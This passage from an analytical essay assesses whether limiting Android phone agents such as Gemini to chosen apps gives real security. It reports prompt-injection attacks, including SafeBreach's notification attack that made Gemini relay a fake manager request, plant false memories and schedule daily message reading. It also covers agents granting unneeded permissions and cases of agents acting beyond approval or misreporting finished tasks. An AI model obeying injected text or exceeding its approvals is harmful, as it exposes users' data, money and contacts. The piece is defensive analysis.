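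Private information can spread the same way. Android's sandbox keeps the ride app out of the messenger's files, but the agent can read a chat in the messenger and paste part of it into a note to the driver. People also copy text between apps, but they usually know which parts of a conversation a driver should not see.

The number of possible paths grows faster than the number of apps. If the agent visits each of n apps once, text can pass from any app to any later one, which gives

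n(n − 1) / 2

paths. Two apps have one path, three have three, and six, the maximum for a session, have 15. Most of these paths will be harmless in practice. A session that starts in a coffee app and ends in a messenger worries the user less about what the coffee shop learns than about what a hostile menu might make the agent write to friends. The order of the apps therefore matters as well as their number, and it is safer to finish with outside text last, when the agent has no powerful app left to operate.

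No published test appears to have measured this route in Computer Control. In the phone tests described earlier, agents could often move freely between apps, and researchers did not separate harm caused by shared context from harm caused by broad access.

An assistant could reduce the risk by clearing its context before each new app and passing on only the value the next step needs. In the example, the ride app would receive a street address and nothing else from the chat. An attacker could still falsify the address, but an instruction about the type of car would not get through. Android controls the apps but cannot enforce this, because the assistant controls the model's context. Google's developer guide sets no rule for what information the assistant may carry from one app to the next.

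### Memory and scheduled actions

When a session ends, the target apps close, but anything the assistant has stored elsewhere remains. The false name that SafeBreach saved was harmless, but a false delivery preference could cost the user money, because the assistant might apply it to later orders without any new injection. At a hypothetical loss of €40 per changed delivery address, a false preference that affects ten orders before the user notices would cost €400. All ten orders could take place in a permitted app and follow Android's rules.

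Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a false entry planted through the phone can also influence Gemini on a tablet, a computer or a smart speaker. Revoking an app's permission on the phone would not remove the entry. The user would have to find and delete it, and may have no reason to look for it if the mistakes it causes seem ordinary.

A scheduled action can cause harm even when the user is not using the assistant. In SafeBreach's demonstration, one successful attack created a task that would read the user's messages every evening. Each run exposes the assistant to new text, so the attacker gets another opportunity every day without waiting for the user to ask about notifications. A more robust model would make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the task would keep running until somebody cancelled it.

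Android keeps some records that could help the user trace such a task. In the code for AppFunctions, utzcoz found a history of calls that distinguishes a user's request from a scheduled one. Android keeps the entries for seven days. The history covers only calls made through AppFunctions, so a false memory or a scheduled task that uses another route might not appear there.

For memory and schedules, asking the user for separate confirmation seems more useful than limiting which apps the assistant can use. The assistant could show the exact memory or recurring task on the screen and wait for the user to press a button that only the system can draw. SafeBreach's attack succeeded because a spoken "yes" could apply to a question other than the one the user heard. Placing the button beside the words "read my messages every day at 8 pm" makes that mistake much less likely.

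### Features with their own permissions

According to Google's instructions, screen automation does not work on apps available as Connected Apps, which Gemini reaches directly. Gemini does not use the separate display or the strict rule for those apps, and the user cannot watch its work in the live view.

Google also warns that Gemini can share information from a chat with Connected Apps. Suppose a user asks Gemini to compare two products in a shopping app, and a hostile review contains an instruction to email the results to the seller. If the user has permitted only the shopping app, the session can't open Gmail. But if Gmail is a Connected App, Gemini may be able to send the email without opening it. The attack's success then depends on how Google isolates Gemini's other tools from text in the session, and on whether the model or a filter detects the instruction.

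AppFunctions gives agents another route into apps. It has its own permission and its own consent for each pair of agent and app, and utzcoz found no connection between its code and that of Computer Control. Blocking an app in one does not automatically block it in the other, so a user who wants to keep an agent out of an app altogether has to check more than one setting.

Users can block Gemini's access to notifications by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings, according to The Hacker News. They can also turn off the Google app's permission to read, reply to and control notifications. Either choice removes the route that SafeBreach used, but it also removes a feature that is particularly useful while driving.

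A flaw made public in July 2026 showed that settings that bar an agent from certain apps can also fail. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) reports that someone holding a locked phone could get Gemini to send a text message without the PIN, and could also reach apps that the owner had barred Gemini from using. WhatsApp, for example, reconnected to Gemini, and the connection still appeared in the settings after the owner unlocked the phone.

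A Google spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that this was a known bug that also affected phones other than Google's Pixels, and that a fix would arrive that week. The security company Bitdefender reports that The Register had received accounts of the problem since May. According to the phone news site PhoneArena, the flaw affected Android 16 phones whose owners had allowed Gemini on the lock screen.

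This flaw is relevant to scoped access because it overrode a restriction the owner had already set. The owner had disconnected WhatsApp from the assistant, and a fault in the assistant's lock-screen controls reconnected it without asking for the PIN. The attacker needed the phone in their hand, so a stranger could not have used the flaw through a product review. The flaw also did not give access to a Computer Control session, which Android refuses to start on a locked phone, according to utzcoz's reading of the code.

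Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reports that unreleased code contains text about letting trusted apps operate permitted apps "even if the screen is locked". The user would first have to pair the trusted app with the phone by entering a PIN. Google may never release this feature, but if it does, a future lock-screen flaw could expose apps that the agent operates through the screen as well as those it reaches directly.

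### People who act on what an agent tells them

The list of target apps does not restrict the user, so if injected text makes an agent give false information, the user may carry out an action that the agent could not. SafeBreach demonstrated this with a notification that made Gemini announce a fake message from the user's manager, asking for research documents to be uploaded to a shared folder. Gemini did not need access to the documents because the user had it.

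Yair could also run this attack without knowing anyone's name. The injected text instructed Gemini to use a real sender from the notifications it had just read, so an attacker could send the same text to many people. Gemini's spoken summary made the deception more convincing because a driver cannot easily check the original message.

An agent in a grocery app could mislead its user in a similar way, by reporting that the payment failed and that the user should enter their card details on a certain website. The strict rule would keep the agent out of the browser, but the user could still open it themselves. It would help if the assistant clearly separated what the app shows from its own conclusions and linked to the original text.

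Messages spread the harm to other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manipulated agent messages 200 contacts asking for €300 each, and 2% of them pay. The contacts lose €1,200, although the agent used only one permitted app and spent none of its user's money. Revoking the agent's access afterwards does not recall the messages or return the payments.

Some recipients may use agents of their own. If one in ten contacts has an agent that reads incoming messages, and each of those agents obeys the injected text 20% of the time, the average number of further phones affected is

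200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4

Each of those phones could then send the message to another 200 people, so the attack would grow. At the lower compliance rate of 0.28% used earlier, the average falls to 0.056 and the attack would soon die out. A limit on recipients can also stop the spread. If the messenger lets an agent write to only one person per task, the average is 0.02 even with the weaker model.

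## How users and agents come to approve more than a task needs

A scoped grant stays narrow only if the people and programs that approve requests keep it narrow. Android can hold an agent to a list of apps, but the user decides which apps go on it, whether Android should ask again next time, and whether to confirm the last step of a task. Users can approve too much in three ways:

- They press "Allow" without reading the request.
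- They read the request but misjudge it, for example because they think a task needs some data that it doesn't.
- They choose a standing approval, such as Android's "Always allow", to avoid further requests.

These failures need different remedies. Clearer wording can help someone who misjudges requests, but not someone who doesn't read them, and someone who has chosen a standing approval will never see the clearer wording. (Deception, as in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, can defeat even an attentive user.)

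Android users ignored permission requests long before phone agents existed. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed others in a laboratory for *Android Permissions*. According to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012), 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed. Phones now mostly ask when an app first needs a permission, which makes the request harder to overlook but interrupts the user more often.

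### A test of rules that users write themselves

One hope for scoping is that people will set better limits in advance, when they have time to think, than in the middle of a task. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

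One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
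|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on requests and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved by the participant | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for action type and order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

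The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

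It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it. But selection can't explain the weaker protection overall. Of all 245 actions, including those the rules settled automatically, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

Participants' rules about private information are the clearest evidence against relying on users to write good scopes. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a rule of "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with any task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They could not know what the tasks would require, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible. But when the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23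 agreed. Participants also received 56 requests for actions they had earlier said an agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

Firm rules worked as intended, although "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But people rarely chose firm rules. Like Yan's "ask", Android's "Ask every time" postpones the decision without narrowing what the user may then approve.

Yan's definition of overreach covers more than harmful actions. For 31 people, the rules led to a request to call the airport and confirm the flight. All of them approved it, and some may have been glad of the call. It is harder to see why 15 of 31 approved a public post announcing that they were traveling. However, no real money or data was at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger,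 at 25 points, among the 94 people from the original assignment.

Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control. Those whose rules protected them least did not feel noticeably less in control than the others.

### Sharing data that a task does not need

Some people approve too much even when they are paying attention. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used responses from 203 of the 205 people they recruited online. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and decided which data it could share with various services. A quarter of the questions included data that the service did not need. The researchers asked about privacy first, to make people more careful, and warned them that the assistant might collect too much.

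Almost all participants (95.1%) chose "always share" at least once, but each person answered 20 questions, and a single "always share" for a film recommendation was enough to count. On average, participants chose it for about a third of decisions. They chose it for 22% of finance decisions and 56% of entertainment decisions.

The evidence for misjudgment is stronger. Before deciding what to share, participants selected the data they thought each task needed. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it. Many people were trying to give the assistant what it needed but misjudged what that was.

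A phone user can approve access to an app that the task doesn't need. If an assistant requests both the messenger and the ride app to book a car, the user may assume that it needs the messenger to find the address, even if the ride app already has it. The system's dialog shows the names of the apps, which doesn't help the user notice that one is unnecessary.

### Standing approvals as a way to stop the requests

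In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who used AI agents how they dealt with permission requests. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the requests, and only three said they read them carefully. The agents in this study ran commands and used files and email on a computer.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used coding agents, then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. These answers are self-reported, and few people like to admit carelessness, so it may be more common than reported.

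One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure and shouldn't count as evidence of what a user wants. If a tired user has approved ten messages without reading them, an assistant that learns a preference from those approvals will send the eleventh without asking.

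The survey also gives some evidence that protection makes people less careful. Of the practitioners surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. That may be reasonable if the environment keeps any damage inside it. But a phone user would be wrong to treat Android's separate display as that kind of environment, because the agent still works in the user's own accounts.

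When users stop reviewing an agent's requests, the agent can do real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files on computers. Problems with the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the paper covers only cases that went wrong, these numbers don't measure how often letting an agent act without asking leads to trouble.

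An attacker might also try to tire the user out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. On a phone, injected text could make an agent ask the user to confirm one harmless action after another before asking for the approval the attacker wants.

### What a 93% approval rate means

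Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Salerno and colleagues, among others, repeat the 93% figure. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

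A high approval rate does not by itself show that people approve too much, because most requests may be harmless. If d is the share of requests that are dangerous, then

approval rate = (1 − d) × share of safe requests approved + d × share of dangerous requests approved

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%, while someone who approves everything has a rate of 100%. The approval rate therefore barely distinguishes complete protection from none. A rate of 93% could even mean that people were rejecting too many safe requests.

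Anthropic measured how often people approve requests they should refuse, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue could explain that decline, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so some may have felt that nothing was at stake. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with an automated reviewer, which caught 89% of the same commands. Still, the rate is so low that these objections probably explain only part of it.

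Claude Code users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, though many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, as a developer may prefer another way to write the program.

According to Anthropic's data, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them first. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

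Switching to "Always allow" may be less reckless than it looks. A user who would catch only 13.6% of dangerous requests gives up only that much protection and saves a lot of time. A user who would catch 60%, as in Yan's group that was asked to approve every action, gives up far more. The better the requests are, therefore, the more protection a user loses by giving standing approval.

### How far the evidence applies to phones

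| Study | Who took part | What they dealt with | Phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 308 survey respondents and a laboratory group | Installing apps | Yes, but without an agent |
| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | A simulated day of everyday tasks | No |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 online participants | Data requests from an imagined assistant | No |
| Li and colleagues | 16 users of AI agents | Files, commands and messages on a computer | No |
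| Salerno and colleagues | 18 interviewees, 107 survey respondents | Coding agents | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Code users and 1,053 paid testers | A coding agent | No |

None of these studies observed people using an agent on a phone. Yan's is probably the closest, because it used ordinary people and everyday tasks.

Phone users should tire less from repeated approval requests. A developer may face dozens or hundreds a day, while Gemini showed Singh one pop-up for each new app, which won't wear out someone who orders dinner twice a week. But phone users may be more likely to misjudge what they approve. A request to run a command at least shows the command, whereas Android's dialog covers a whole app and appears before the agent has done anything in it. Approving "Allow Gemini to use your messenger" would allow both a reply to the landlord and a message to all 200 contacts.

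Requests seem to work better when they describe a single action in plain language. Participants in Yan's study who had to review each action refused about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ in too many ways to credit the wording alone, but "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easier to judge than a line of code.

Both rates are well below the 90% rate at which users noticed a wrong order before paying in the earlier example of a hostile review. The total loss in that example was €168. It would be about €680 at the 59.6% refusal rate and about €1,450 at 13.6%. Users might notice a strange item in their own shopping cart more often than testers refuse an unfamiliar command, but a design that relies on nine in ten users noticing is optimistic.

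### When the agent answers the permission dialog

An agent that works across a whole phone also encounters permission requests meant for its user. An app may request access to the microphone or contacts in the middle of a task, and the agent has to respond before it can continue. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how agents respond to these requests.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* tested agents based on four models on 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, the researchers showed the agent an imitation Android permission dialog. Some dialogs requested necessary permissions, such as notifications for an alarm clock, while others requested unnecessary ones, such as microphone access to let the user turn off the same clock's alarms by voice. Each agent faced four versions of the dialog for every task, for a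 total of 1,072 trials.

The researchers then repeated the trials with extra instructions for the agent to identify the task, decide whether the task strictly needed the permission, and refuse if it did not.

| Model | Necessary permissions granted | Unnecessary permissions granted | Necessary, with extra instructions | Unnecessary, with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0% |
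| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0% |

The extra instructions almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but the agents also refused most of the necessary ones, such as notifications for an alarm clock. A shorter reminder to check whether the task required the permission worked better for some models. With it, Gemini still granted 94% of necessary permissions, while its unnecessary grants fell to 22.7%.

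A separate experiment changed only the name of the app requesting a permission. During a calendar task, the agents granted the permission in 26 of 32 trials when the request came from Calendar, and in none of 32 when it came from a music app called PiMusic. Suspicion of a music app that interrupts a calendar task is reasonable, but it is worrying that the name Calendar made approval so much more likely. During a music task, the agents granted the permission in 9 of 32 trials for Calendar and 12 of 32 for PiMusic, so they weren't simply trusting system apps.

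The task also affected whether agents approved a request. In another experiment, the Calendar app requested the user's contacts, saying it needed them to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The agents agreed in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have given more weight to whether the app belonged to the task than to the stated reason.

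These grants widen the app's access, not the agent's. If an agent lets the clock app use the microphone while setting an alarm, the app keeps that permission after the agent has stopped, until somebody revokes it. The user may never learn that the app has microphone access. An agent that runs many tasks could leave a dozen apps with permissions that none of the tasks needed.

Scoping has a clear advantage here because Computer Control keeps Android's permission dialogs off the agent's display, whereas an agent with full accessibility control can answer them. Scoping doesn't block prompts within an app, such as those to save a card or join a paid membership. A scoped agent can still press "Accept" on these, and may do so for the same reason, to finish the task.

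The tests all used imitation dialogs, one agent framework, and models that are no longer the newest. They involved no attacker, so the results show how agents handle ordinary requests from ordinary apps.

### Making the narrow choice easier

Yan's participants had to choose between a rule for a whole category and being asked every time. Perhaps they would have set more limits if narrower ones had been available. Li and colleagues built a system, ConLeash, that offers such limits. When an agent wants to email a sales brochure, for example, ConLeash can offer a standing approval that covers only certain files and recipients. The agent can then send similar emails without asking, but has to ask again before it attaches a file from another folder or writes to someone else.

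The 16 participants used both ConLeash and an ordinary interface. With the ordinary interface, they chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of decisions, which gave the agent unlimited use of the tool each time. With ConLeash, they chose a standing approval in 46.3% of decisions, always with a boundary. ConLeash also let 41.9% of the agent's actions through under boundaries users had already approved. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

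The study is good evidence that people won't always choose the broadest option to avoid interruptions. Many will accept a narrow one if it saves them as much trouble. But the study counted users' choices and didn't measure harm. Users can still choose a boundary that is too wide, and more than three times as many standing approvals means more actions that nobody reviews.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 agent actions that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while an ordinary "Always Allow" detected none. The count used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the comparison favors ConLeash, and many of the actions may have been harmless.

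On a phone, the equivalent might be "always allow messages to Lily" or "always allow orders from this shop up to €30". ConLeash can offer these choices because it receives each action as structured data, with the recipient and the file listed separately. A tap on the screen doesn't include these details, so AppFunctions would suit this kind of approval much better than Computer Control.

Other designs reduce the number of decisions or make each one more informative:

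- **Approve the plan.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask once about a plan instead of about every step. The approval is less useful if the agent has to change the plan along the way.
- **Show the combined effect.** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions. Opening a photo of an ID and replying to a landlord may each look harmless, but a screen that showed them together would reveal that the photo was about to leave the phone.
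- **Leave time to cancel.** Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that the user can undo. The agent goes ahead unless the user stops it.
- **Add friction where it matters.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends deliberate obstacles that keep users engaged, along with monitoring that flags careless approvals. Google may have less freedom to do this, because European rules limit the friction it can add for rival assistants.

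An automated reviewer can also handle routine decisions. In Yan's study, it cut requests from 18 to ten per person, and participants still blocked nearly as much overreach as those who decided every request themselves. But such reviewers make mistakes about consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed, for instance because they had approved something similar before.

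### Who sets the limit, and what enforces it

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for agent permissions and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, none of them on phones. The main ways to set a limit, with their costs, are:

| How the limit comes about | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers every request | The user sees each action | Tiring, and people stop reading |
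| The user picks from fixed options | Quick and familiar | Often too coarse for the task |
| The user describes the limit in plain language | Flexible, with little to learn | An AI model usually has to interpret it |
| The user writes structured rules or code | Precise | Few people can or will do it |
| An AI model predicts the limit from the task | Almost no effort | The user may not know what the limit is |

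An agent can misinterpret a user's limits even when the user has been firm. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete" would apply to the right ones. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Li and colleagues had more success with limits in plain language. Their system enforced 45 of the 48 that participants wrote, but it could not interpret "don't touch my photos".

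Either ordinary program code or an AI reviewer must then enforce the limit. An AI reviewer can handle cases that nobody anticipated but may misjudge them. Michael and Roesner searched 21 proposals for any that combined little effort for the user, formally defined limits and enforcement that always gives the same answer in the same case. Several had two of these properties, and none had all three.

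The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent requests and an AI reviewer that users could barely control. Claude's chat app did not always ask for permission under the setting "Needs approval". It once created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. These tests date from May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

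Computer Control requires much less of users than Yan's rules did, since they only have to say yes or no to a list of apps. The poor results for those rules therefore don't show that Android's app limits fail. But they suggest that if Google added limits inside apps and left users to set them, many would choose to decide later. Safe defaults, such as blocking messages to new recipients, would protect people who never open the settings.

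Users also need a way to take permissions back. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them change or revoke a permission after granting it. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder in an existing session. Google's promised switches for each app would help Android users who remember what they approved, but approvals that expire when the task ends would also protect users who forget.

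## Is scoping security theater?

Calling scoping security theater implies both that it prevents little harm and that it makes people overconfident. Limiting which apps an agent can use could prevent a great deal of harm and still leave people more confident than they should be.

### Schneier's definition as a test

Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, coined the term "security theater". Barry Popik's *Security Theater*, an entry on the phrase's history, quotes Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* on countermeasures that provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality". Schneier (2009), in *Is Aviation Security Mostly for Show?*, gives the example of the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns in the months after the September 2001 attacks.

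Schneier considers security theater harmful when it makes people feel safer than they are, but useful when it calms excessive fear. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a hospital where newborns wore ankle tags that set off an alarm at the ward door. He puts the chance of an abduction in the US at 1 in 375,000, so the tags could prevent very little harm, but they calmed parents who were more afraid than the risk justified.

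The real benefit of scoping is how much it lowers expected harm compared with full accessibility control, and the felt benefit is how much the user believes it does. Testing scoping means checking whether the real benefit is above zero and whether the felt benefit exceeds it. In pure security theater, the felt benefit is positive and the real benefit is zero.

The earlier worked example, with its invented losses, gives opposite answers for different grants. Suppose a user rightly expects to lose €1.00 per task under full accessibility control, and believes that any limit on apps removes nine-tenths of the risk. Against an attacker who takes the worst action within reach, the benefits are:

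| Grant | Real benefit | Felt benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rides and groceries | €0.99 | €0.90 |
| Bank and messenger in one session | €0 | €0.90 |

Scoping can be security theater for some grants and not for others on the same phone. The user is slightly safer than they feel with the grocery grant, but the bank and messenger grants make them more confident without making them any safer.

Nobody seems to have measured how much safer scoping makes users of phone agents feel. In Yan's simulated day of errands, people with the least protective rules felt about as much in control as the others, so confidence may not depend much on how well a limit works.

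### Signal's objection to agents in operating systems

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messenger Signal, argues against agents much as the sceptic does. In a July 2025 interview reproduced in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she described an agent that books a restaurant. It needs the calendar to find a free evening, a browser to search, a credit card to book, and the user's contacts and messages to tell their friends. She compared giving an agent this access to breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between the operating system and the apps.

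Four months later, she called agents an "existential threat" to secure messengers and to anyone who builds apps (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*). An agent would need access to a user's Signal messages, she said, and "that access is an attack vector". She also called the way companies build agents into operating systems "very reckless".

Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari explained the technical reason that December in a talk, *AI Agent, AI Spy*: encryption can't protect a message if the operating system takes a picture of it before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. Their examples were Google's Magic Cue suggestions, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Microsoft's Recall, which keeps a visual record of what the user does. Google's screen automation did not reach phones until the following March.

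Tiwari and Whittaker ask for tighter limits and don't argue that limits are useless. They want users to be able to grant or refuse AI access app by app, and developers to be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out by default. According to Digital Watch's summary of the July interview, Whittaker's concerns stem mainly from how companies implement agents.

Computer Control partly meets these demands. The system asks for consent to each app, and an agent can operate only apps on Google's list. But Google decides which apps are on that list, whereas Tiwari and Whittaker want the developer to decide.

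No limit on a single phone can address one part of Signal's objection, because the messages are also on the other participants' phones. If a journalist keeps agents out of Signal but a source lets an assistant read their chat, the assistant also captures the journalist's messages.

### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Whittaker's restaurant example can be combined with the evidence on injection and approvals to make a stronger argument than she makes herself:

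1. Nobody can rule out prompt injection.
2. An agent needs powerful apps to be useful.
3. Users approve more access than a task needs.
4. Therefore, a scoped agent can do nearly as much harm as one with full accessibility control.

**Injection.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports the first premise. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats form input as data. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection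 in the same way.

The sceptic's first premise is sound, but it shows only that the risk of injection is above zero. In the worked example, scoping can save at most €0.014 per task with the more robust model, compared with €1.00 with the weaker one. The risk of injection is also the main reason to scope an agent. If injection became impossible, limits on apps would matter only for mistakes, overreach and dishonest assistants.

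Whittaker's restaurant task requires several powerful apps if the agent does everything. But a user who picks the evening and messages their own friends can leave the search and booking to an agent that works only in a restaurant app. They lose some convenience, but the agent never sees their messages. Google's first six target apps offered only rides, food and coffee, so Google evidently thought such narrow errands were worth automating.

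The premise currently holds for some tasks but fails for many others. It may hold for more over time, because Slack, Teams and Outlook are already on Google's list, and people who like having an agent order lunch will probably want it to answer mail too.

**Broad approval.** The studies described earlier leave little doubt that people often approve actions they should refuse. With Android's scoped agents, even someone who agrees to every request can't add an app that Google has left off its list or put more than six apps into a session. By contrast, a single careless approval can give an accessibility service access to nearly the whole phone. Users' poor judgement is therefore a reason to have some limits that they can't relax.

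### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires the agent to have access to powerful apps during nearly every task. The premises imply only that some tasks need those apps and that users sometimes add them unnecessarily.

The size of the gap is easy to estimate with the same invented losses. Suppose that a task costs €1.00 on average if the session includes the bank's app, and €0.012 if it includes only rides and groceries. Under full control, every task costs €1.00. Under a scoped grant, the average depends on how many tasks need the bank and on how often users include it anyway:

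| Tasks that need the bank | Users include it only when needed | Users also include it in half of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.11 | €0.56 |
| 30% | €0.31 | €0.65 |
| 90% | €0.90 | €0.95 |

The sceptic is right about the bottom row, where scoping reduces the loss by at most a tenth. In the top row, careless approval makes the average loss five times as high, but that is still little more than half the loss under full control. So whether the sceptic is right overall depends on what people use agents for, and no published data show that.

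Schneier's writing on airports suggests another argument that scoping is theater. If guards screen shoes, he argues, attackers will hide explosives somewhere else, and the money is wasted. An attacker who can't reach the bank's app might likewise turn to whatever the agent can reach. In Schneier's examples, though, the new target is just as good for the attacker, such as a shopping mall instead of a train. An attacker confined to a grocery app has to settle for a wrong order worth €60 instead of a €5,000 transfer. Schneier's objection is stronger if the agent can still use a messenger, because that gives the attacker a more attractive substitute.

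### Riskier tasks behind visible limits

A visible limit on an agent may encourage people to hand over tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. Isolation similarly made the coding practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey more willing to grant permissions.

Whether this cancels the benefit depends on what the user would have done without the limit. A user might give an agent 200 grocery errands a year, at a total expected loss of €2.40. Reassured by the limits, they might also let it handle 50 tasks in the messenger, at an expected loss of €0.20 each. These tasks add €10, so a fifth of the tasks now account for about four-fifths of the expected loss.

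If the same person had previously used an agent with full accessibility control for the 200 errands, their expected loss has still fallen from €200 to €12.40. But if they had never used an agent, it has risen from zero to €12.40, and all they get in return is the time saved. The comparison with full control isn't relevant to people who had never used an agent. There are probably many of them, because Gemini comes with the phone and a third-party agent takes some effort to set up.

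Before a user adds a messaging app, the system could show that the agent will be able to read every chat and write to every contact. This would help more than a warning that agents can make mistakes. It would bring the benefit users perceive from scoping closer to the actual benefit, which is Schneier's standard for a sensible trade-off.

### Monitoring a task that runs in the background

Google tells users to monitor tasks and holds them responsible for the results, but Gemini keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat.

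A rough calculation suggests that users would be right to ignore much of this advice. If a grocery task takes four minutes, watching all of it prevents at most €0.012 in expected losses from attacks, or 18 cents per hour of watching. Watching a task in the messenger would be worth €3 an hour, and watching an agent that can reach the bank would be worth €15. Ordinary mistakes raise each figure, but hardly enough to make a grocery task worth watching.

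Checking only the result is quicker but less reliable. Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't, or complete a purchase without permission. Gemini sometimes shows a plan for the user to confirm before it starts, and checking that plan for a minute may be more useful than watching the live view for several. But the user can't tell from the plan what the agent will do if it later reads a review containing malicious instructions.

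The weakness of monitoring is a reason to limit which apps an agent can open. Android can block the agent from opening the bank's app even while the user is asleep.

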